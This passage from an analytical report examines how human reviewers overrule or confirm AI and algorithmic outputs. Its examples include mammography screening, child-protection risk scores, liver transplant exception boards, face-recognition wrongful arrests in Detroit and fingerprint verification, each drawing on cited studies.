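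### Why the pairs turned down real cancers

The AI had recalled 93 of the 117 cancers that the pairs rejected in the AI arm. Warren and colleagues knew the exact location of the cancer in 84 of these cases. In 36 of them, the AI had boxed the wrong place. In 24, it had boxed only the cancer, and in 20 it had boxed the cancer but also healthy tissue. The other four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one and missed another.

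When a pair of readers rejected a box around healthy tissue, they had judged that tissue correctly, and the AI was right to recall the woman only by luck. The recall might still have helped her, since further tests could have picked up a cancer elsewhere in the breast. That leaves 48 cases in which the AI had marked a real cancer and two experienced readers overruled it.

The study's totals make carelessness an unlikely explanation. Its percentages imply that the AI recalled about 105 women whose cancers were found only later, and the pairs overruled 80 of those recalls, or 76 per cent. They also overruled 74 per cent of its 3,124 recalls of healthy women, so they were no more likely to keep these correct recalls than the false ones. But they overruled only 13 of its roughly 330 recalls of women whose cancers the original programme had found. The pairs could recognise reasonably visible cancers,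 but nothing they were shown helped them tell fainter ones from false alarms.

A pair that could see nothing suspicious inside the box also had good reason to overrule the AI. Excluding cancers found at the original screening, only about one in 31 of the women the AI recalled for tests had cancer. After arbitration, about one in five of the women recalled did.

The pairs were wrong about these women, but they mostly seem to have lacked usable reasons to decide otherwise. The AI calculated a score for each box but didn't display it. It also didn't show whether it had detected a mass or specks of calcium, and it didn't compare the images with earlier ones. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. In about two thirds of the cases with earlier images, the readers said those images had changed their decision.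 They may have seen a mark that hadn't changed in three years and concluded that it was harmless, knowing that the AI couldn't make the comparison.

Distrust of the AI may also have contributed. The readers said they were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87 per cent of the 93 cases, compared with 48 per cent of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. At the end of the study, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five options. But distrust of machines can't fully explain the rejections, because the pairs also rejected 30 of the 51 interval and next-round cancers that the two human readers had flagged.

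Warren and colleagues recommend displaying the AI's confidence, giving it earlier images and making its output easier to explain. Confidence scores would help only if they were higher for real cancers than for false alarms. A plausible explanation for each of the 3,124 false alarms might persuade pairs to recall more healthy women. The researchers also raise the possibility of offering some women extra imaging or an earlier repeat screening. The pairs had to either recall a woman or send her away for three years, and neither is a good choice when the evidence is weak.

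The study can't show whether two arbitrators do better than one, because pairs made every arbitration decision.

### When the AI's answer comes first

The pairs in London looked at the images before they saw the AI's boxes, whereas Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, displayed the AI's score and markings from the start of each AI-assisted reading. Three breast radiologists at a Swedish hospital read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two of them read each case separately, and if either flagged it, two of the three discussed it and decided together. They read all the cases without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it.

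After discussion, sensitivity was 81 per cent without AI and 75 per cent with it, while specificity rose from 67 to 86 per cent. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had missed. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it flagged far fewer cases than the radiologists did on their own. When they could see its output, they moved towards its threshold. When the first readers changed their minds, it was nearly always from suspicious to normal.

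The design can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading, because nobody reread the cases without the AI. Some of the changes may have been due to ordinary inconsistency.

The discussions did not recover any of the missed cancers. In the session without AI, the radiologists recalled 431 of the 444 women flagged. Of the 13 they dropped, 11 had cancer and 2 did not. In the session with AI, they dropped 15 women, 11 with cancer and 4 without. In both sessions, they would have made fewer mistakes by recalling every woman either reader flagged.

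In London, arbitration removed 33 false alarms for each cancer it lost. Much of the contrast with the Swedish results comes from how common cancer was among the cases. Most of the cases that the Swedish radiologists flagged were cancer, so dropping one was usually a mistake, while 93 per cent of the London arbitrations concerned women without cancer. An organisation that trials a panel on a convenient set of mostly wrong decisions could misjudge how the panel would perform on its ordinary caseload.

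The German screening programme has used a different order. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose whether to read each case with AI support. The software, made by Vara, a company that employs two of the authors, labelled the least suspicious cases "normal" in advance. For the most suspicious cases it had a "safety net", which alerted radiologists only after they had judged the images and seen nothing wrong. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

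Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times. After the usual consensus conference, attended by both readers and a head radiologist, 541 of these women were recalled. Of those recalled, 204 (38 per cent) had cancer, compared with 14.5 per cent of all women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other reader might have flagged some of them.

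After statistical adjustment, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 without, and the AI group had slightly fewer recalls. This comparison relies heavily on the adjustment because radiologists chose which software to use case by case. Some used the AI software to read the cases labelled "normal" and switched to another program for the harder ones.

About a quarter of the consensus conferences in the AI group, 8,032 out of 32,341, concerned women whose images the AI had labelled "normal". These conferences led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers that the AI had missed, or about one for every 400 conferences.

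Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were for real cancers. Some were surely false alarms, but the London study gives good reason to expect that others were correct. The researchers plan to find out by following the women for two to three years.

### Adding the AI as a third reader

A programme can also keep both human readers and add the AI as a third. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, did this for 15,356 women at one German screening unit. Two radiologists read each case without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist or the AI flagged a case, it went to a consensus meeting of both radiologists and a programme director, who could all see what the AI had marked.

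The unit found 115 cancers, 10 of which only the AI had flagged. Finding those 10 required discussing 861 more cases at consensus meetings (2,264 instead of 1,403) and recalling 149 more women (838 instead of 689). Nine of the 10 were invasive, all of a slow-growing type. The AI missed 13 cancers that people found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative.

An average reader found 76.5 per cent of the 115 cancers, two readers found 91.3 per cent, and one reader with the AI would have found 96.5 per cent. The difference between the last two figures could be chance, but it would make sense if a person and a machine miss fewer of the same cancers than two people do. All these percentages overstate sensitivity because they leave out cancers that nobody flagged or that the meetings rejected. The meetings rejected 712 of the 861 cases that only the AI had flagged, and without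 follow-up nobody can say how many of those women had cancer.

Reviewing the AI's extra flags may not require a group. Lehnen and colleagues describe an earlier project by Ng and colleagues in which a single radiologist reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged, and the programme found 7 per cent more cancers. Lehnen and colleagues used group meetings and found 9.5 per cent more. The AI systems and the women screened were different, so the comparison is weak, but one reviewer seems able to get much of the benefit.

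Eisemann and colleagues summarise two other large studies that used AI to save readers' time. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI detected 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 per cent fewer women. In MASAI, a randomised trial, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a case. Early results showed about 20 per cent more cancers detected, with a margin of error that extended down to zero, and a recall rate of 2.2 per cent instead of 2.0. Neither result shows how many cancers were missed, because counting them takes years of follow-up. MASAI's approach could suit other kinds of review because it reserves the second person for cases where an error is most likely, but the cases that the AI wrongly scores as low-risk get the least scrutiny.

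### Knowing that the first reader was a machine

Reviewers might treat an opinion differently if they know it came from software. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this on cases from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read each case first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then acted as second readers and could accept, remove or add boxes. In half of the cases, chosen at random, they were told whether the first reader was a person or an AI.

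When the second readers knew that the AI had gone first, they corrected one of its errors in 19.1 per cent of readings, compared with 13.6 per cent when they didn't know. These percentages are shares of all readings, not just those where the AI was wrong. In a statistical model that compared equally good first readings, the second readers were also about twice as likely to reach the right answer after the AI as after a human. This is the opposite of what we would expect from automation bias.

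Across the whole experiment, second readers removed 193 false alarms left by first readers, human or AI, but caught only 20 of the 52 cancers that first readers had missed. It's easier to reject a marked box than to notice a missing one. Second readers also dismissed 13 correct findings by the AI. Even with their extra scrutiny, final accuracy was lower after the AI than after a human (80.8 per cent against 85.0 per cent), because the AI had raised so many more false alarms.

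Telling reviewers that an opinion came from a machine takes almost no effort, and it seems to have helped here. But the second readers had also seen a summary of the AI's typical mistakes and knew they were in a study. Officials who see the same software's output every day already know it comes from a machine, so the label alone may not make them more careful.

### Majorities that contradict the machine

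None of the mammography studies measures how often a majority is right when it disagrees with the AI, but a study of broken bones does. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, had seven radiologists separately examine 336 X-ray images of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones fragile. The radiologists worked at first without AI. The researchers then picked out the 86 instances in which at least five of the seven, reading without AI, had disagreed with its result.

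When at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases, or 88 per cent. They were right in all 26 cases where all seven contradicted it, and in 50 of the 60 where five or six did.

A panel that overturned the AI's output whenever five of its seven members disagreed with it would have caught about 54 per cent of the AI's errors, not 88 per cent. The study's totals show that the AI missed 80 fractures and marked 62 that weren't there, and the panel would have corrected about 76 of these 142 errors. It would have reversed only about 4 per cent of the AI's correct outputs. Requiring a large majority made objections very reliable but would have left nearly half of the errors uncorrected.

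The conditions also favoured the radiologists. They specialised in children's X-rays, and the AI hadn't been trained on this rare condition, so even individually they were more accurate than the AI. They also hadn't seen its answer, so their majorities are weak evidence of whether a group would disagree with it in discussion. When the radiologists reread the images with the AI's markings, they raised fewer false alarms but missed an average of 47 fractures each, up from 41.

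### Decisions with no later truth

In the London study, the arbitrating pairs removed about 3,900 false alarms from the AI arm but lost 24 of 349 cancers that the original programme had found. They lost another 93 that came to light only through follow-up of women who had been sent home. Without that follow-up, arbitration would have looked close to ideal. An agency whose panel often overrules its software, and is usually right to do so, could be missing similar losses.

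Most agencies can't run that check as thoroughly, because their decisions change what happens next. If a court places a child in care, nobody learns whether the child would have been safe at home. Agencies could still follow up a random sample of cases where a panel rejected the software's warning, as Eisemann and colleagues intend to do with rejected alerts.

When later events never show whether a decision was right, the judgment of a better-informed panel can sometimes be used instead. In the fracture study, the "truth" was the joint opinion of two consultants who had the child's medical details and earlier X-rays, which the seven radiologists lacked. An agency could similarly have a small group re-examine a sample of decisions with more time and evidence than the original reviewers had. If the group saw only the same file, it would probably repeat some of the same mistakes, and the agency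 would take the agreement as proof that the decisions were right.

The percentages from breast screening shouldn't be applied to other decisions, because they depend on how common errors are and how hard they are to see. The pairs' difficulty with unexplained warnings is more likely to recur elsewhere. A welfare panel that sees only a high risk score, and not what produced it, has as little information as a pair looking at a box around apparently healthy tissue.

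Screening readers can also recall someone for further tests, and many panels have no similar option. A recall doesn't commit anyone to treatment, and the tests usually settle whether the person has cancer. For a face match, the nearest equivalent is checking the suspect's alibi. Panels that can order a simple check like this don't have to either act on a doubtful output or discard it.

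## Team decisions in child protection and organ allocation

A child protection investigation can resolve doubts that the case file leaves open, but it takes up scarce staff time and can traumatise families who have done nothing wrong. US agencies receive about four million reports of maltreatment a year and cannot visit every family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how teams of social workers in a large Colorado county chose which families to investigate when they could see a risk score.

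### Showing teams a risk score at random

Three or four teams meet in this county each weekday morning to review new reports. Each team has about five social workers, from a pool of about 170, and is led by at least one supervisor. One member looks up the family's records while another types notes into a shared document, and the team talks until everyone agrees on what to do. Teams send an investigator in about 30 per cent of cases.

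The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Software scored each child from 1 to 20 on how likely the authorities were to place the child in foster care within two years. The likelihood of placement was under 0.5 per cent for a score of 1 and 48 per cent for a score of 20. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and didn't use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. A child with no history could therefore score low even if the caller described sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate.

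The software showed the score for randomly chosen households and withheld it for the rest. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but didn't require it. A score appears in the notes for 73 per cent of the cases where one was available. The analysis covers 4,681 children.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure how the children fared. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as those for injuries or drug exposure, into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score. For comparison, children whom the authorities removed from home during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 per 100 children to 13.

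The 21 per cent figure is uncertain. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference in injuries at least this large about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.068), which misses the usual standard of 5 in 100. The index just meets that standard (p = 0.046), but the researchers specified only its six components in advance, not the index itself. They also left out about a third of the children originally randomised, some because of a fault in the randomisation. However, all six components moved in the same direction, and when technical problems hid the score from teams that should have seen it, the children fared much like those in the control group. The trial found no clear effect on removals from home or on new reports about the same children.

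### How the teams used the score

Teams with access to the score didn't investigate more families, or more of the high-scoring children, but they seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had access to the score, though this result is also borderline. Random assignment had made the two groups of families similar, so the difference suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising which children they could safely leave alone. Investigators, who weren't told the score, found existing injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had access to it, compared with 6 per cent when the team didn't.

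Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising the family's history, which left the team freer to consider what was new. Their evidence is the discussion notes, from which a statistical model that sorted them by topic could predict slightly better than chance whether a team had access to the score. Teams with access were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". A high score indicates that the family has a long history, but the team has to work out from the allegation whether something has changed.

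The benefits came mostly in difficult cases, such as when the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This fits the explanation, but the changes in wording were small and the researchers chose the word lists themselves. They also can't rule out that just seeing a number reminded teams to think about the family's past.

The child protection teams behaved differently from the laboratory groups that used COMPAS to settle their disagreements. They knew that the software's score didn't take the allegation into account, and their training included examples of why they shouldn't decide by the score alone.

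### Estimating what the score would have done alone

The researchers couldn't test what would happen if the software made the decisions, because the law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score. Instead, they estimated the outcome from the control group by ranking the children by score and assuming that the agency investigated the top 30 per cent.

If the software would have made the same choice as the team, Grimon and Mills used the child's actual outcome. If the team investigated a child whom the software would have passed over, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the software. If the software would have investigated a child whom the team passed over, the result depended on how much an investigation helps, so the researchers tried a range of values for that benefit.

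Teams with access to the score did better than this generous estimate for the software unless visits were assumed to have very large benefits, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore suggests that the teams at least roughly matched the software's best case, but it doesn't establish that they protected children better than the software would have alone.

Another calculation concerned a rule requiring teams to investigate the highest-scoring children. In the control group, uninvestigated children who scored 20 later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, harm among such children was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. Seeing the score had apparently led teams to find most of the children the rule was meant to protect, so the rule would have added little.

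Software deciding alone would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the unaided teams did. Among children with below-median scores, however, the unaided teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, and this gap largely disappeared when teams had access to the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

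### What the trial shows about teams

A team decided every family's case in the trial. The researchers randomised access to the score, not the use of a team, so the trial doesn't show that teams make better decisions than single social workers. Grimon and Mills suggest that group discussion contributed to the benefits, citing research on juries among other things, but one worker with the same score and allegation might have done just as well.

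Team size varied from day to day, mostly between four and six. The score's overall effect on children's health was not detectably greater in larger teams, though on some measures disadvantaged children benefited more from it. Team sizes were not randomly assigned, and larger teams may have met on days that differed in other ways. An agency deciding whether to add a sixth member would learn little from this comparison.

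### When Allegheny County's scores were wrong

The Colorado trial can't provide a catch rate, because its score predicted risk and wasn't a recommendation that could be marked right or wrong. A computer fault in Allegheny County comes closer. After the county introduced its own 1-to-20 tool in August 2016, the system sometimes calculated scores from incorrect data, mainly because it recorded zeros where a family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff saw and did. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

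In Allegheny County, a single call worker decided whether to investigate each report. If the child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases with the mandatory label and overrode the label in the other 34 per cent. When only the fault had produced the label, they overrode it in 43 per cent of cases and investigated the other 57 per cent. Staff were therefore only somewhat more likely to override a label when it was wrong.

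Staff did better with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Workers could override a score in this range without a supervisor's approval, so the study's clearest evidence of people correcting wrong scores comes from decisions that one worker could make alone.

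These workers could still look up the family's correct records, knew what the caller had said, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the possibility that people hired later would not do so well. "Wrong" here means only that the displayed score differed from the one the tool should have calculated, and a worker who ignored the screen entirely could appear to correct many such errors. But staff did respond to the scores, investigating more of the highest-scoring families and fewer of the low-scoring ones after the tool arrived.

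The published figures don't include how often supervisors refused requests to override the tool, so they can't show whether their review prevented mistakes or caused them.

### Five doctors vote on an exception

Like Allegheny County's supervisors, the US National Liver Review Board considers only requests to depart from an automated score, but five people vote on each request instead of one person deciding it. A formula, called MELD for patients aged 12 or over and PELD for younger children, calculates how urgently each patient on the waiting list needs a liver. The formula can understate the need of patients with some conditions, including certain liver cancers, and the hospital can then request a higher score, known as an exception.

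Exceptions are common, particularly for children. *The Accuracy of Nonstandardized MELD/PELD Score Exceptions* found that 1,182 of 2,026 children with chronic liver failure who joined the waiting list between 2016 and 2021 received an exception. If doctors override a formula for more than half of a group of patients, the formula probably needs a system review.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national transplant system, sets the National Liver Review Board's rules. A computer approves a request automatically if the patient meets the criteria in national policy and the hospital accepts the standard score for that condition. Other requests go to one of three specialist boards, for liver cancer, other adult diagnoses or children. Under OPTN's *National Liver Review Board Operational Guidelines* (2020), the system assigns each request to five random members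 of the relevant board, and at least four must vote for it.

Both numbers still applied in June 2025, according to the minutes in OPTN's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Subcommittee* (2025). Members had 21 days to vote but decided most cases within a week. If they did not decide in time, the patient received the exception automatically. OPTN's *Review boards* lists a July 2025 version of the guidelines, so some details may have changed.

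The subcommittee was considering whether three votes should be enough for approval. This threshold matters more than keeping an odd number of reviewers, which one member wanted in order to avoid ties. When approval takes four votes, a request with three votes for and two against fails, so ties are impossible in practice. Suppose each reviewer independently has an 80 per cent chance of approving a deserving request and a 30 per cent chance of approving an undeserving one. Requiring four votes out of five approves 74 per cent of deserving requests and 3 per cent of undeserving ones. Requiring three raises these figures to 94 per cent and 16 per cent.

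Members asked for data on how many more requests would have passed if three votes had been enough. The voting records might understate the number, because voting closes once the result is settled. A request fails after two objections, so the other three members may never record an opinion.

### Appeals and missing votes

A hospital can appeal against a refusal, but the patient can't. The first appeal goes back to the same five doctors, and OPTN advises the hospital to answer the comments of those who voted no. This is a quick way to correct a refusal caused by missing information. It is less likely to help if the doctors misjudged the evidence they had, because they must change their own minds, whereas a benefits tribunal has not already ruled on the case. A further appeal goes to an Appeals Review Team, which discusses cases on a call, and a final one goes to OPTN's liver committee. In June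 2025, each of these two stages required one vote more than a majority.

The United Kingdom has a panel with a different structure for patients who don't meet the national criteria for joining the liver waiting list. *United Kingdom National Appeals Panel* (Hakeem et al., 2026) describes how each of the country's seven transplant centres has one vote, but the centre making the request can't vote on it. Approval takes at least four of the remaining six votes. The centres vote as institutions, whichever doctors represent them.

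Appointing several reviewers doesn't ensure that they all take part. In the US board's first four months, a quarter of its members had cases reassigned at least three times, according to OPTN (2020). The rules then called for removing anyone who failed to vote three times in a year. OPTN proposed a looser rule, under which the board's chair would decide whether to remove a member who failed to vote on more than 5 per cent of assigned cases. Each member votes separately, so OPTN could identify who hadn't voted.

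### From eleven regional boards to one national board

Until May 2019, 11 regional boards decided these exception requests. In *United Network for Organ Sharing regional variations in appeal denial rates*, Gish, Wong and colleagues examined 6,533 applications from 2005 to 2008 and found that regions differed considerably in how often their boards refused appeals. A patient's chance of receiving an exception could therefore depend partly on where they lived. OPTN replaced the regional boards with a national one to reduce these differences, and gave the new board's members common guidance.

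In *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report*, Foutz (2022) compared two years under the old system with two years under the new one. Hospitals must renew an exception every 90 days, so Foutz counted first requests and extensions separately.

| | Regional boards, May 2017 to May 2019 | National board, February 2020 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First requests | 12,491 | 10,083 |
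| First requests approved automatically | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| Extension requests | 15,389 | 12,686 |
| Extensions approved automatically | 26.4% | 69.3% |
| All requests sent to human reviewers | 21,280 | 10,649 |

The number of requests that people had to review fell by half, partly because a change in September 2020 let the computer approve any extension for liver cancer if the patient met standard criteria and the hospital asked for the standard score. OPTN had in effect turned a decision that reviewers made repeatedly into a written rule. In June 2025, the subcommittee's chair wondered whether OPTN could do the same for other diagnoses that the board nearly always approves. Such rules save reviewers' time and treat similar patients alike, but nobody then looks for the unusual patient whom the rule doesn't suit.

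Approval rates for first requests fell under the national board, while those for extensions stayed about the same. Noreen, Hirose and colleagues (2020), in *An Early Look at the National Liver Review Board*, had already found a lower approval rate in the board's first months, although it was rising. In the two years that Foutz studied, the national board approved 87.8 per cent of first requests for adults with liver cancer, 64.3 per cent for adults with other diagnoses and 71.5 per cent for children.

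The approval rate could have fallen even if individual doctors became no stricter. Under the regional rules, the chair could break a tie in the patient's favour, so a request could succeed with half the votes, whereas the national board requires four out of five. The same doctors casting the same votes would have approved fewer requests under the new rule. Automatic approval also removed many of the easiest cases from the board's review.

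Requests from every region now go to the same national pool of reviewers, which removes the differences between regional boards. But two groups of five doctors from that pool could still reach opposite decisions about the same patient. OPTN could measure how often this happens by sending each request in a sample to two groups.

The available studies followed patient outcomes. In *18 Month Impact of the National Liver Review Board*, Foutz, Noreen and colleagues (2022) found that rates of leaving the waiting list had become more similar for patients with and without exceptions, and that more patients without exceptions were receiving transplants. This looks like an improvement, because before the new board, exceptions had given some patients an advantage over others with similar need. However, OPTN changed how it distributes livers across the country in February 2020, and the pandemic began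 a month later. Either could have affected who received a transplant, so these studies don't show how much of the improvement came from the board.

The national board did reach decisions faster, which matters because patients can't use an exception until the board approves it. At the June 2025 meeting, one member suggested checking how many patients had died or become too sick for a transplant while a request was pending, though the member suspected this was uncommon. In the US heart transplant system, patients receive a higher priority first and a board reviews it afterwards. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* found that more than a quarter of these patients had a new heart before the board received their application. The boards later refused the requests of 174 people who had already received transplants.

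## Routine second checks of face matches, fingerprints and medicines

The US liver board asks five doctors to vote, but police units, forensic laboratories and hospital wards usually have one colleague check another's work. One children's hospital in Sydney requires about 1,250 such checks of medicines a day. Both people review a machine's output when they check a face match, whereas the second person reviews a colleague's judgement when checking fingerprints or medicines. Many of the obstacles to catching a mistake are the same in all three settings.

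### How a face search produces a lead

To search for a face, police submit a "probe" image, such as a still from a security camera. Software compares it with a database and lists the photographs that look most like it. An examiner then compares the candidates with the probe and either picks one as a lead or rejects them all. The American Civil Liberties Union of Maryland points out that a list of several people must contain false matches, since only one of them can be the person in the image. If the suspect's photograph isn't in the database, every candidate is a false match.

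The examiner's task is difficult because the software selects candidates who look like the suspect. *Selecting police super-recognisers*, a study of officers with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, made its tests harder by using face recognition software to find similar-looking strangers.

Suppose that an examiner mistakes only one look-alike in 100 for the person in the probe. If a search returns 73 innocent people and each comparison is independent, the examiner has a 52 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁷³) of accepting at least one of them. A second examiner with the same skill would reduce the error rate to one in 10,000 comparisons only if the candidates they checked were chosen at random. In practice they check a candidate who looked enough like the person in the probe to convince the first examiner, so they are more likely to make the same mistake.

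A unit could instead give the second examiner all 73 candidates without revealing the first examiner's choice. If the second examiner picked somebody else, or nobody, the unit would know that the lead was doubtful. Both examiners could still pick the same look-alike, but their agreement would be stronger evidence than if the second had only signed off on the first's choice.

### Averaging the judgements of face experts

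In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) measured how much more accurate several experts are together than one alone. Participants compared pairs of photographs and rated how sure they were that both showed the same person. They included forensic examiners, who write reports for courts, and reviewers, who make quicker decisions about matters such as visa applications. Examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers were all more accurate than students, but individual scores varied widely.

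The researchers then averaged the ratings of several forensic examiners. The averages were substantially more accurate than individual examiners' ratings, and also more consistent, because averaging made up for the weaker performers. The researchers also ran four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017 on the same test. The newest scored above the median examiner, and combining its ratings with one examiner's gave better results than combining two examiners' ratings.

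In a real search, the software has already chosen the candidates for their similarity, so its score adds little independent evidence about them. A police unit that wanted to combine an examiner with software instead of hiring a second examiner would need a different algorithm, and even that might err on the same blurred image.

Averaging also uses information that a sign-off discards, because a colleague who can only sign or refuse can't record a slight doubt. If one examiner rates a pair +1 on a scale from −3 (different people) to +3 (the same person), and another rates it −2, the average is −0.5, which leans towards different people. The experts in the study gave their ratings without conferring, so the gain came from separate judgements. Discussion might have increased or reduced the gain.

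The gain also depends on experts making different mistakes. According to *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers decide quickly and confidently and tend to answer "same person", whereas forensic examiners are slower and don't have this bias. If two super-recognisers check each other's matches, their shared bias makes it more likely that both will accept a look-alike. Agreement between examiners needs similar caution, because Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* that examiners agreed with one another more than super-recognisers did, although both groups were highly accurate.

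### Three approvals before a wrongful arrest in Detroit

Police in Detroit have wrongfully arrested at least three people after false face matches. One was Robert Williams, arrested in 2020 for a theft from a watch shop. The Gander (2024) reports that the software had wrongly flagged his driving-licence photograph as a likely match for a man in security footage. The police department had no specific policy on face recognition at the time. The department says it later wrote one with "three independent sign offs", according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

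Three people also approved the match that led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest in 2023, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). A man had reported being carjacked at gunpoint after spending time with a woman he had just met. Police found footage of a woman returning his phone at a petrol station and ran a still from it through face recognition software. The image was not high-definition, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The search returned 73 candidates. An examiner narrowed them down to Woodruff, a crime analyst reviewed the lead and a manager confirmed it.

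The victim then picked Woodruff from a photo line-up. A police captain approved the request for an arrest warrant, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it. On 16 February, officers arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, at her home. When the officer in charge of the case saw Woodruff, the officer knew immediately that she was not the woman in the footage.

By then, seven people, including the victim, had endorsed either the identification or the warrant. The match failed first, and the peer review did not correct it. Both reviewers were checking a lead from the same poor image, so they had little chance of finding evidence that the examiner had missed. The line-up failed next. It used an eight-year-old custody photograph of Woodruff rather than the one the search had returned, but software had still selected her for her resemblance to the suspect. The captain, the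 prosecutor and the magistrate then approved a case built on these earlier steps.

The police had other evidence that might have exposed the mistake. A man they arrested in the stolen car said he was Facebook friends with the woman in the image and called her "Trinidad". Woodruff's criminal record mentioned a tattoo on her upper right arm, but the officer had seen no tattoo on the woman in the footage. Woodruff's lawyers argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. The three people in the intelligence unit had none of the information from these checks in front of them when they compared faces.

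The approvals also made the mistake harder to reverse. The officer testified that the decision to keep Woodruff in custody was "above" her because there was a valid warrant. She told a magistrate that Woodruff was the wrong person, and the magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff spent about ten hours in custody, and the charges against her lasted until 7 March, 19 days after her arrest.

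The judge dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer in August 2025. She called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons", but found that the officer had not deliberately or recklessly left anything material out of the warrant application. The ACLU argued that the face match had tainted the whole investigation (*Woodruff v. Oliver*, 2024). The judge found its points about the technology's limits compelling but did not rule on them, because Woodruff had not adopted the argument.

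### What the 2024 settlement changed

In June 2024, Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to follow new rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the full rules, which require two examiners and a supervisor to sign off on every lead. That is one more person than Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires, but at least as many people approved the lead that pointed to Woodruff. The first examiner must "corroborate" the lead with the second, but the rules do not require the second to work without knowing whom the first has chosen.

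The settlement's more useful changes concern the evidence police need after a match. They can no longer arrest someone or request a warrant based only on a face match and a line-up. They also need independent evidence, such as phone data or DNA. Before a witness sees a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence besides the match points to the suspect. The person who runs the line-up must not know who the suspect is, and the photographs must date from around the time of the crime. These rules would probably have prevented Woodruff's arrest, because little besides the match and the victim's choice in the line-up connected her to the crime.

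The settlement also makes the quality of a match easier to judge. Each lead must come with a report that shows the original probe image, describes any editing, and lists features that could make the result unreliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. It must also give the number of other photographs of the same person in the database and the date each was taken. An investigator can then ask why the software picked one photograph of that person and not the others.

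Detroit also agreed to audit its cases back to 2017 and to notify prosecutors of any arrest or warrant that lacked independent evidence. But the police now seem to use face recognition very little, according to BridgeDetroit, so it may take a long time to learn how well the new rules work.

### Fingerprints, with and without the first answer

Fingerprint laboratories also use a second examiner to verify conclusions. In blind verification, that examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimated how well blind verification works by comparing different examiners' decisions on the same pairs of prints. The examiners judged the prints themselves, not a machine's recommendation.

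When two prints came from the same finger, the examiners wrongly decided 8.8 per cent of the time that they didn't. A second examiner working independently would have disagreed with 81 per cent of these mistakes and repeated the other 19 per cent. If the two examiners' misses were independent and both were equally accurate, the second would have repeated only about 8.8 per cent. In the model used earlier for pairs of reviewers, these figures give a correlation of about (0.19 − 0.088) ÷ (1 − 0.088), or 0.11. That is far below 0.5, the correlation at which a second reviewer contributed only half as much as one whose errors were independent.

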